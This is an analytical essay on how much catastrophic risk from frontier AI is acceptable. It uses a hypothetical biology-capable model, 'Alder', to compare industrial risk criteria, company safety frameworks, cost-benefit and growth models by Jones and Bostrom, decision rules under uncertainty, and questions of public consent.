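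Critics quoted by Koessler and colleagues say that ALARP is vague, encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation. ALARP also sets no maximum level of risk. If a model posed an enormous risk that no affordable safeguard could reduce, the developer would still comply with ALARP, because it would have done everything reasonably practicable. Regulators therefore combine ALARP with an upper limit.

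### Accidents that could kill a million people

Limits on each person's risk work badly for global disasters. Suppose an AI-enabled pandemic killed a million people once a century. With eight billion people alive, the average person's risk of dying in one would be about 1 in 800,000 a year, close to the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable.

HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It considers the risk of an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the case of industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the risk was only just tolerable.

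One could try to extend this criterion to larger disasters with the formula

*F*(*N*) = 1/5,000 × (50/*N*)^*a*

where *F* is the highest tolerable frequency per year of an accident that kills *N* or more people, and *a* sets how quickly tolerance falls as the number of deaths rises. If *a* is 1, the limit falls in inverse proportion to the deaths. If *a* is 2, it falls with their square.

| Deaths | Limit if *a* = 1 | Limit if *a* = 2 | Upper limits that regulators have set |
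|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 (HSE, industrial sites) |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 (ONR, nuclear sites) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 10,000 (UK, transport of dangerous substances); 1 in a billion (Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels) |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion | |

For a million deaths, the version with *a* = 1 gives a frequency of 1 in 100 million a year, and the version with *a* = 2 gives 1 in 2 trillion, which is 20,000 times lower. The choice between them is partly moral. With *a* = 1, the number of deaths multiplied by the frequency stays at 0.01 a year, so a million deaths count as a million times as bad as one. With *a* = 2, a death counts for more if many others die at the same time. That might be right for disasters that overwhelm hospitals or bring down governments, since survivors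 suffer too and recovery is harder. But it also means spending more to prevent a death in a large disaster than in a small accident, and the same money might save more people elsewhere.

Regulators' limits don't follow either line. ONR's limit for 100 deaths is stricter than both, although it covers both immediate deaths and deaths from radiation over the following century. For 1,000 deaths, the British and Swiss limits that Koessler and colleagues cite from a survey differ by a factor of 100,000.

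Extending the criterion to a million deaths does not give a justified limit for AI. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Ministers were judging one existing site, with its particular benefits and possible improvements, so they were deciding on an option in Fischhoff's sense. The criterion covers one site at a time, and nobody has said whether the AI equivalent would be a model, a company or the whole industry. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* also describes a policy of not enforcing risk reduction where the concern is purely societal, meaning that many people could die together but no individual's risk is high.

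The original criterion is still useful for comparison. If each successful attack with Alder's help killed at least 50 people, even the lower estimate of 0.002 attacks a year would be ten times the frequency that HSE considers intolerable for a chemical plant. Anyone who wants to release Alder should be able to explain why a looser standard is appropriate, perhaps because Alder's benefits are much greater than a plant's.

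### Why AI developers use capability thresholds

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The thresholds could be based on capability, estimated risk or other measures, but companies have mostly used capability, which is easier to test. Risk also depends on how many people want to attack and how well society can defend itself. Governments have much of the intelligence about attackers, while companies have the information about their models.

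Capability thresholds can therefore be set at the wrong level. If few people could carry out an attack even with help, a threshold might trigger expensive safeguards for little benefit. A company might also tolerate far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing, because the two thresholds aren't measured in a common unit.

Koessler and colleagues proposed that companies first define risk thresholds, then use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. A risk model links the two kinds of threshold by tracing the steps from a capability to a harm.

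The formula for Alder's residual risk can serve as a simple risk model. If the developer will accept no more than *L* extra attacks a year, the largest tolerable uplift is

*u* = 1 + *L* / (*A* × *s* × *f*)

Suppose *L* is 0.001. Without any uplift, the people who get past the safeguards would carry out *A* × *s* × *f* successful attacks a year. Under the lower set of assumptions, that is 0.005 attacks a year, so the threshold is a 1.2-fold uplift. Under the pessimistic set, it is 0.5 attacks a year, so the threshold is a 1.002-fold uplift. No feasible trial could detect an uplift that small, so the developer would have to assume Alder had crossed the threshold.

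This calculation shows a weakness in the proposal, since uncertainty about attackers moves the capability threshold by as much as it moves the risk estimate. But a developer that picks a threshold by intuition has the same uncertainty and hasn't stated it. Writing out the calculation lets others challenge its assumptions and shows when to revise the threshold, for instance if better screening of DNA orders makes attacks less likely to succeed.

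Koessler and colleagues give another good reason for setting a risk threshold in advance. A company with a finished model has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But a fixed threshold gives the company an incentive to produce a low risk estimate instead. One remedy is to have separate assessors estimate different steps of an attack, so that none of them can easily steer the overall estimate.

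### What developers have promised

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale harms from the most capable general-purpose models. For each such risk, a company that signs the Code must define measurable tiers based on what its model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached, though it may use other criteria if tiers don't suit the risk. The company must justify why its criteria keep the risk acceptable, and must leave a safety margin for uncertainty. It may go ahead with development, release or use only if it judges the risks acceptable.

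The Code requires companies to have a standard and explain it, but sets no maximum probability or number of deaths. Two companies could both comply while accepting very different risks.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 safety frameworks published by AI companies. The study, carried out for the organisation SaferAI, uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, treats them, and governs the whole process. Each framework received a score on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

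| Developer | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

The median overall score was 18%. A company that combined the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%, which means much of the shortfall was avoidable.

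The companies scored especially low on stating a risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company will accept. Meta got 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others were below 10%. None of the 12 stated its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, though some gave a severity. xAI referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, and OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither said how likely such an outcome would have to be before the company stopped. Stelling and colleagues also found no documented process for choosing a tolerance, and almost no commitment to seek outside guidance or public input.

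These scores measure what companies wrote, not how safe they are. A careful company with a brief document would score badly, while one that described a far too lax threshold could score well. The scoring involves judgement, and SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, write its framework. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, after the assessment closed. The finding that the frameworks state no probability is more reliable than the rankings, because anyone can check it by reading the documents.

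### Comparing a model with its rivals

Under some frameworks, developers judge a model by its marginal risk. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed weaker safeguards if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI had a similar clause. Meta's commitment to stop development applied only to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

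A sound argument for this is that if an equally capable model is already available as open weights, withholding Alder would deprive patients of its benefits and barely hinder an attacker. Fischhoff's point about options supports the same conclusion, because it implies that the developer should compare the world with Alder to the world without it. Koessler and colleagues also prefer to measure marginal risk where AI adds to an existing danger such as cyberattacks, provided that companies state the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means many more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

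If a model's risk is measured against the models already available, each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose that every developer may release a model if it raises the frequency of attacks by no more than 10% over that baseline. After ten successive releases, the frequency could be 2.6 times the original, and after 25 it could be nearly 11 times, even though every release passed the test. No company would have had to report the total increase.

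Assessments of marginal risk can also miss risk when two companies release models at about the same time. If Alder and a rival model give attackers the same help, removing either one changes almost nothing, so each developer can truthfully say that its marginal risk is close to zero. Yet removing both would eliminate the added risk. Koessler and colleagues raise a related worry that if companies count models their competitors are expected to release, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

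A developer deciding about one model has reason to consider its marginal risk, but a government can restrict all such models at once, so it needs to know the total risk. Developers could report both the increase over today's models and the increase over a fixed baseline, such as the risk in a chosen year. Similarly, operators of nuclear sites in the UK often give each facility a share of the permitted risk, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) compares the sum with the limit for the whole site. Doing this for AI would be much harder because someone would have to divide the permitted risk among competing companies.

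### When nobody knows the probability

A serious objection to all numerical limits for AI is that they are meaningless if nobody can estimate the probabilities. There are few past incidents to learn from, attackers adapt, and experts were badly wrong about something as simple as how many novices would finish a laboratory task. A company could declare a limit of 1 in 100 million and then produce an estimate that meets it, even if the actual risk were higher.

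The objection is weaker when the limit is far from the estimates. For example, both figures for Alder are above 1 in 5,000 a year, so if that were the limit, more precision would not change the result. The figures aren't true upper and lower bounds, but anyone defending a figure outside them would have to say which assumption was wrong. If the limit falls between the estimates, the developer needs a rule for handling doubt, such as requiring the pessimistic estimate to pass. Deciding how strict to make that rule requires the same value judgement about missed dangers and false alarms that arises in testing.

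The objection is much stronger for extremely low limits. Showing from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that a disaster happens less than once in 100 million years would take about 300 million years without one. The alternative is to rely on a model of how the disaster might happen, but *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) points out that the model itself could be wrong. Suppose a safety argument puts the risk at 1 in 100 million a year, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake and the risk is really 1 in 10,000 a year. The overall risk is then about 1 in 9 million a year, or 11 times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

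Aviation engineers can't directly observe a failure rate of one in a billion, so they calculate it from the failure rates of parts they have tested. They also add backup systems and learn from a long record of flights. AI developers have nothing comparable for an attacker who tries a new trick. A numerical limit is therefore more useful for showing that a model is too risky than for showing that it is safe enough.

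Nuclear regulators already treat risk figures with some caution. ONR's draft gives its figures no legal status and lets inspectors focus on how bad an accident could be when they are unsure how likely it is. Koessler and colleagues similarly recommend that, until risk estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions about AI but not determine them. Records of near misses and smaller harms would help improve the estimates, as would combining companies' data on misuse with governments' intelligence about attackers.

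Companies can state a limit on risk before they have better estimates. OpenAI, for example, has already defined severe harm, and it could add the highest yearly probability of causing such harm that it would accept. Outsiders could then debate whether that limit is too high, even while nobody can be sure that a particular model meets it.

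## Weighing public risk against the benefits of deployment

Cost-benefit analysis is the usual way to compare a risk with the benefits that come with it. An analyst lists the options, predicts the effects of each, converts them into a common unit (usually money), adjusts for when they happen and adds them up. The option with the highest total is best, provided the analyst has left out nothing important.

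Suppose releasing Alder to everyone would lead to treatments that save 1,000 lives a year, and each extra attack would kill 10,000 people. The two risk estimates are still 0.002 and 0.8 extra attacks a year. Offering Alder only to verified hospitals and laboratories still keeps nine-tenths of the benefit with a tenth of the risk.

| Option | Lives saved by treatments | Net lives saved, lower risk estimate | Net lives saved, higher risk estimate |
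|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 1,000 | 980 | −7,000 |
| Verified access | 900 | 898 | 100 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

General release saves 82 more lives than verified access if the lower estimate is right, and 7,100 fewer if the higher one is. If *p* is the probability that the higher estimate is right, the rule for weighing missed dangers against false alarms favours verified access whenever *p* is above 82/(82 + 7,100), or 1.1%. The developer can therefore reject general release unless the developer is almost certain that the lower estimate is right.

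If the only alternative were to withhold Alder, general release would look better until *p* reached about 12%.

The effects of a catastrophe are much harder to predict than those of a smaller attack. An attack that kills 10,000 people leaves most hospitals, courts and markets working, so an analyst can measure the harm by the number of deaths. A pandemic that killed a billion people could destroy the institutions that would help the survivors recover.

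### The value of a statistical life

The table counts only lives, but general release would have other benefits, such as saving people time at work. To compare these with lives, analysts use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the total amount a large group would pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, the VSL is $14.2 million, the figure the US Department of Transportation (DOT) uses for 2025. Economists estimate such figures mostly from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, and from surveys.

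If general release saved its other users time worth $5 billion a year, the time saved would count as much as 352 lives. Verified access would then be better only if *p* were above 6%.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is partly a policy choice. In 2023, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed doubling it for children. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites a comment by the economist Kip Viscusi that there was "no sound rationale" for this approach. According to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026), the US Environmental Protection Agency has stopped putting a money value on the deaths it prevents by limiting fine particles and ozone, because it considers its past estimates too uncertain. But leaving a benefit out of the total has the same effect as valuing it at zero, which is a worse estimate than an uncertain one.

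The VSL works only for small risks. At $14.2 million per life, avoiding a 50% chance of death would be worth $7.1 million to each person, but hardly anyone could pay that. Many people would also not accept such a risk for any sum. For catastrophes, economists therefore often use utility, a measure of how good a life is for the person living it.

### Discounting

Analysts usually give less weight to effects that happen later. At a discount rate *r*, an effect *t* years from now counts for 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* of its full value. A million deaths 200 years from now count as about 137,000 deaths today at a rate of 1% and about 2,700 at 3%.

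One reason to discount money is that people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. This is not a reason to discount their deaths, and richer people pay more to avoid dying. A catastrophe could also leave future people poorer than us, in which case an extra dollar would matter more. Another reason is that future people might not exist, but an analyst can account for this by estimating the chance of extinction. The remaining reason is pure time preference, which means caring less about something only because it comes later. People may reasonably treat their own futures this way, but it is much harder to justify when someone else bears the harm.

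### How much extinction risk could growth justify?

Suppose an AI system would double everyone's consumption if it worked and kill everyone if it failed. Life at present consumption is worth 6 units of utility, and death is worth 0. If *δ* is the chance of extinction and *u*(*c*) is the utility of consuming *c* times as much as today, a planner who wants the highest expected utility should deploy the system if

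(1 − *δ*) × *u*(2) > *u*(1)

so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − *u*(1)/*u*(2).

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, *γ*. When *γ* is 1, utility is logarithmic and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount:

*u*(*c*) = 6 + ln *c*, so *u*(2) = 6.69 and the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/6.69 = 10.4%.

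When *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before:

*u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c*, so *u*(2) = 6.5 and the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/6.5 = 7.7%.

However rich people became, their utility would never reach 7. Even unlimited consumption would therefore justify a risk of at most 1 − 6/7, or 14.3%.

| Consumption rises | *γ* = 1 | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10.4% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
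| 10 times | 27.7% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| Without limit | Anything below 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

The value of 6 comes from *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023). A VSL of $10 million spread over 40 remaining years is $250,000 a year, about six times the $40,000 that Jones uses for average US consumption. If a year of life were worth only three times consumption, the acceptable risks for a doubling would rise to 19% with *γ* = 1 and 14% with *γ* = 2.

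### Jones's models of growth and extinction

Jones (2024) begins with an AI that raises consumption by 10% for each year of use and has the same chance of causing extinction each year. For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and a planner decides how many years' worth to accept. As people get richer, they have more to lose and gain less from further growth. The planner should therefore accept more years only until the value of a year of life, as a multiple of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

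With a risk of 1% a year, that ratio is 10, while life is currently worth 6. If *γ* is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. With a risk of 2% a year, the ratio is 5, so they should never start. Jones calls these risk figures "completely made up", but the answer depends heavily on them.

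The paper's other model has a one-time risk of extinction when people adopt the AI. If they survive, growth rises from 2% a year to 10%, or consumption immediately becomes unlimited. Everyone has a 1% chance of dying each year from ordinary causes, and the planner also discounts the future by 1% a year. Jones then works out how the acceptable risk changes if AI halves ordinary mortality, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

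| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, longer lives matter far more than wealth, because extra consumption soon adds little while an extra year of life is worth about as much as the years before it. With 1% mortality and 1% discounting, a person's future is worth roughly 1/0.02, or 50 years of life. Halving mortality raises that to 1/0.015, or 67 years. Even without extra growth, that increase is worthwhile at any risk below 25%.

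The effect is this large only if AI brings a very large medical advance. If AI cut mortality by only a tenth, the same equations would give an acceptable risk of about 10% for *γ* = 2 and 10% growth. That is still twice the figure without any medical benefit.

Caring more about the future lowers the acceptable risk if mortality stays the same but raises it if mortality halves. When Jones lowers the discount rate to −0.45% in the case of unlimited consumption with *γ* = 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with unchanged mortality, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. With halved mortality, it rises from 30% to 91%. I wouldn't put much weight on the 91%, because Jones holds the birth rate fixed. Lower mortality therefore makes the population grow faster forever, and much of the gain comes from the additional people. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births,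 doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%.

Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as being as bad as the certain death of 10% of people. Someone who thinks extinction is worse, because it also prevents all future lives, should accept less risk. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues more broadly that consumption, utility and survival leave out much of what would make life after advanced AI good.

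### Spending to reduce the risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) takes AI development as given and calculates how much to spend on safety. The paper starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

In the main case, Jones assumes a 1% chance of extinction in ten years' time. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones also values a life at $10 million, sets *γ* to 2 and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy in the March 2025 draft is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP,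 but it was zero in a third of the simulations.

These results appear to contain a units error. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person at the draft's figure of $85,000 a year. That spending lowers each person's chance of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The draft measures spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in years of consumption, which overstates the value of safety by a factor of ten.

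Risk and the value of life enter Jones's formula only as a product, so the correction is simple. The 15.8% figure corresponds to an extinction risk of 10%, and a 5% risk would justify spending 8.3% of GDP. With a 1% risk, the best level of spending is zero if only people alive today count, and about 5% of GDP if the planner also values one future generation in the way Jones suggests. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Large spending could therefore still be justified, but only if the risk is that high or the planner gives some weight to future people.

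It also depends on safety spending being effective, and Jones's assumption about its effectiveness is a guess. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

### The cost of delay

Waiting for a safer system costs lives if the system would have saved them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient who needs risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has long warned about extinction from AI, argues that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might prevent most of these deaths. If it gave everyone the mortality of a healthy 20-year-old, average remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 1,400. Launching it would then raise life expectancy as long as

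(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, which means any *x* below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety improves, the best policy is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

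About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.8% of the world's population. If superintelligence would immediately prevent all of these deaths, a one-year delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many people alive today as would die because of the delay. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of these deaths in its first year, a reduction of about 0.08 points would be enough. The lower figure seems more realistic to me because new treatments need trials, factories and doctors.

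Counting future people changes the calculation again. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and ignores what those people want for anyone else, and adds that most people would reject even a 1% chance of being killed in exchange for living to 1,000. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that counting only existing people is just one part of a plausible moral view. That is a reasonable defense of the paper, but it means that a government can't use the 97% figure to determine what risk to accept.

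Delay can also increase the risk of extinction. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) criticises models in which halting technological progress is safe. Suppose existing biotechnology creates a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year until better defences arrive. If those defences take 20 years to arrive, the total risk is 9.5%. If all technology advances twice as fast, they arrive in ten years and the total risk is 4.9%.

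This argument assumes that technology will eventually make the world much safer and that defences speed up as much as dangers do. It also applies to danger that grows the longer the world remains at one level of technology. Training a new and poorly understood model creates a different danger, which may be the same this year as in ten years. For that kind of risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster progress could either increase or reduce the danger.

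How long to wait therefore depends on what people do with the time. In Gan's model, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on more capable models. If the company develops at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure taken from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. If it does safety research first and follows the same development path later, the chance falls to 8%, but the company gives up 13% of the value of its services over five years. Because the available computing power keeps growing, a company that starts a year late can follow the same path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety.

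These numbers depend on judgements about how well safety research works. If it were much less effective than Gan assumes, keeping the risk below the chosen ceiling would require a delay of more than a year. In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, Houlden (2024) added pauses to Jones's growth model, and later found a mistake in the code. The corrected version favours a pause under some assumptions.

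### Deciding without reliable probabilities

Everything so far requires probabilities, and several people have proposed rules that rely on them less.

The precautionary principle holds that some harms are so serious or irreversible that governments should act before they have proof. A weak version appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, which states that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective protection. Few people would disagree with that, but it gives little guidance on how much to spend on protection. Under a strong version, nobody may deploy a technology until they have shown it to be safe.

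The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, because inaction has risks too. If Alder is withheld, 1,000 patients could die each year, so nobody can show that withholding it is safe. A defender could limit the principle to harms from which humanity could never recover. The principle would then allow a delay that leads to deaths in order to prevent extinction, but it would not settle a choice like Alder, where people could die either way.

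Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein, in *Maximin* (2020), considers it a terrible general rule for regulation but defends it in limited circumstances. The case for it is strongest when officials can't assign probabilities, the worst outcome is catastrophic, and preventing it doesn't mean giving up very large benefits. Sunstein warns that new technologies may also offer a small chance of a "miracle", which maximin ignores.

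The strongest objection is that maximin gives a tiny chance of disaster as much weight as a large one. This can lead to strange choices. Attackers sometimes succeed without Alder, so an attack is possible even if the developer withholds the model. If one attack is the worst thing that can happen in a year, the worst case includes an attack either way, and maximin favours general release because patients at least get their treatments. The same problem arises with extinction, which nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could cause even without advanced AI. People have to judge which option makes disaster more likely, so they need the probabilities that maximin leaves out.

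Robust decision-making is a way to find an option that does acceptably well across many possible futures. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed it at the research organisation RAND in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts test each option against many scenarios, find the conditions under which it fails and try to improve it. They can compare the results by regret, which is how much worse an option turns out than the best available choice. For Alder, the largest possible regret is 7,100 lives for general release, 980 for withholding the model and 82 for verified access. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the same measure to choose rules for AI companies when nobody knows how well safety research works.

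The main weakness of this approach is that its results depend on which scenarios analysts include. If they add one in which an attack kills ten million people, verified access causes 2,000 deaths a year on average even at the lower attack rate, and withholding Alder becomes the better option in that scenario. Analysts have to decide whether the scenario is plausible enough to include, which is itself a judgement about probability. Even so, I think this is the most useful of the three approaches for a decision like Alder, because it shows which assumptions would have to be true for each option to fail.

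Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, consider a regulator that does not know how a company learns about its technology or how far the company's interests differ from society's. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by limiting how fast the technology can scale up and adjusting the limit as evidence arrives. The worst case covers only the company's knowledge and motives, so the regulator still has to start with a probability that the technology is harmful. The best rule also depends on the model. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), which did not allow for learning by waiting, Koh and Sanguanmoo found that the best rule was a fixed tax up to a hard limit.

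### Who gains and who bears the risk

Under cost-benefit analysis, a project is normally justified if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers, even if they never do. A government can often make this fairer by paying people whose homes it demolishes to build a railway, but it can't compensate people who die in a catastrophe.

Suppose a new AI system has a 5% chance of killing everyone. If it doesn't, it makes 35 out of every 100 people ten times richer and the other 65 only 1% richer. If *γ* is 2, average expected utility rises from 6 to 6.005, so the planner in the one-period example would deploy the system. But each of the 65 would accept a risk of at most 0.16% in exchange for becoming 1% richer. They would face about 30 times that risk, almost entirely for the benefit of the other 35.

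Developers and their investors are likely to gain a lot from deployment, which gives them a reason to accept more risk than the public would. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) similarly found that selfish actors who value their own survival should take riskier gambles than would be best for humanity. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows that how companies balance speed against safety depends on market structure and institutions as well as on the technology.

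A society that gives extra weight to those who are worst off may have reason to move faster on AI, and Jones and Bostrom both offer arguments that support this. In Jones's model with *γ* = 2, a year of life is worth 13 times consumption to someone with twice the average consumption, and 2.5 times to someone with half of it. The poorer person has more to gain from growth and should accept a larger risk for the same percentage increase in consumption. Bostrom adds that people who are old or seriously ill may die before a safer system arrives.

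This argument works only if those people receive the benefits. Someone in a country that never gets Alder's treatments bears some of the risk and gains nothing, however poor they are. Bostrom leaves aside which countries and companies would gain most, and I think that omission seriously weakens the argument for speed. A developer that relies on this argument should have to explain how the treatments will reach poor patients.

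Analysts can give extra weight to gains for poorer people. With *γ* = 2, an extra dollar counts four times as much for someone on half the average consumption as for someone on the average. The choice of whether to apply this weight also affects how much poorer people's lives count. A year of the poorer person's life is worth about a fifth as much as a year of the average person's when measured by what each would pay for it, but five-sixths as much when measured in utility. DOT avoids the problem by publishing a single VSL.

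Weights can make a total fairer, but a large enough gain for some people can still outweigh a risk to others. Someone who believes people have a right not to have such risks imposed on them would reject the calculation even if every number in it were correct.

### What economists can estimate

Most inputs to these calculations have a part that research could improve and a part that depends on values.

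| Input | What economists could estimate | What depends on values |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of AI | Effects on growth, health and mortality | Which other parts of a good life count |
| Value of life | What people pay to avoid small risks | Whether every life should count equally |
| Risk aversion (*γ*) | How people choose between safe and risky incomes | Whether to gamble with other people's lives in the same way |
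| Discount rate | Future growth and returns on investment | Whether a death matters less because it happens later |
| Future people | How many there might be, and how well they might live | Whether preventing their existence is a loss |
| Safety spending | How much risk it removes, working with safety researchers | How much to pay for that reduction |
| Distribution | Who would gain and who would be exposed | How much priority to give the worst off |

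Two of the estimates seem especially valuable. One is how many deaths a new AI system would prevent in its first few years, after allowing for clinical trials and the time treatments take to reach patients. Bostrom's case for speed depends heavily on that number, and economists who study how medicines spread could estimate it from past drugs. The other is how much a month of delay or a billion dollars of research would improve safety. Companies could help by recording how much time and computing power they spent fixing each known weakness, and how often attackers got through afterwards.

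## Public consent to imposed risk

A cost-benefit calculation can favour releasing Alder even if most of the people who would bear the risk object. In medicine, a favourable calculation isn't enough, because an operation also requires the consent of a patient who understands it and is free to refuse. People can't give this kind of consent to the risk of a pandemic, because nobody is free to refuse it.

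Suppose the developer sells Alder in 60 countries, but not in Malawi. If someone used Alder to make a contagious virus, people in Malawi could die, even though they never bought the model and never voted for the government that regulates its developer.

### Four kinds of consent

Actual consent means that each person at risk says yes. The developer can get it from customers but not from eight billion people, and a single refusal would block the release. Even in a town of 5,000 where each person is 99.9% likely to agree, the chance that all of them agree is under 1%. If everyone had a veto, patients who need Alder's treatments could also veto withholding Alder, so neither choice would be permitted. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006) that informed consent suits a doctor treating one patient but not a decision that affects a whole group at once.

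People give tacit consent through their conduct. John Locke thought that anyone who travels on a country's roads tacitly agrees to obey its laws. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a man carried onto a ship asleep does not accept the captain's authority by staying aboard when his only way to leave is to jump into the sea. People in Malawi have even less choice than Hume's passenger, because they could not escape the virus by going anywhere else.

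Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under fair conditions, for instance if they knew the facts about Alder but not which country they would live in. They might accept its release to verified hospitals, but only if the treatments also reached Malawi. This is a good test of whether an arrangement is fair, but the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Even if you would have agreed to lend me your car, I can't take it without your permission.

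With delegated consent, people authorise someone else, usually an elected government, to decide for them. This is how the public indirectly agrees to limits on aircraft failures. Of the four kinds of consent, it is the most practical for AI. But Malawians have not authorised the government of the country where Alder's developer is based to decide for them. Their own government would have to agree, perhaps through a treaty, and would need a real chance to refuse.

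### A right not to be put at risk

One argument for requiring Malawi's agreement, even though the attack will probably never happen, is that people have a right not to have risks imposed on them. If someone secretly plays Russian roulette with your head as the target, they seem to wrong you even if the gun doesn't fire.

One objection is that such a right would forbid ordinary activities like driving, which puts pedestrians at some risk. Robert Nozick raised this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asking how small a risk must be for imposing it not to violate anyone's rights. A fixed cut-off doesn't work well because small risks add up. If everyone may impose a one-in-a-million risk of harm, a person exposed to 10,000 such risks has about a 1% chance of being harmed, even though nobody exceeded the cut-off.

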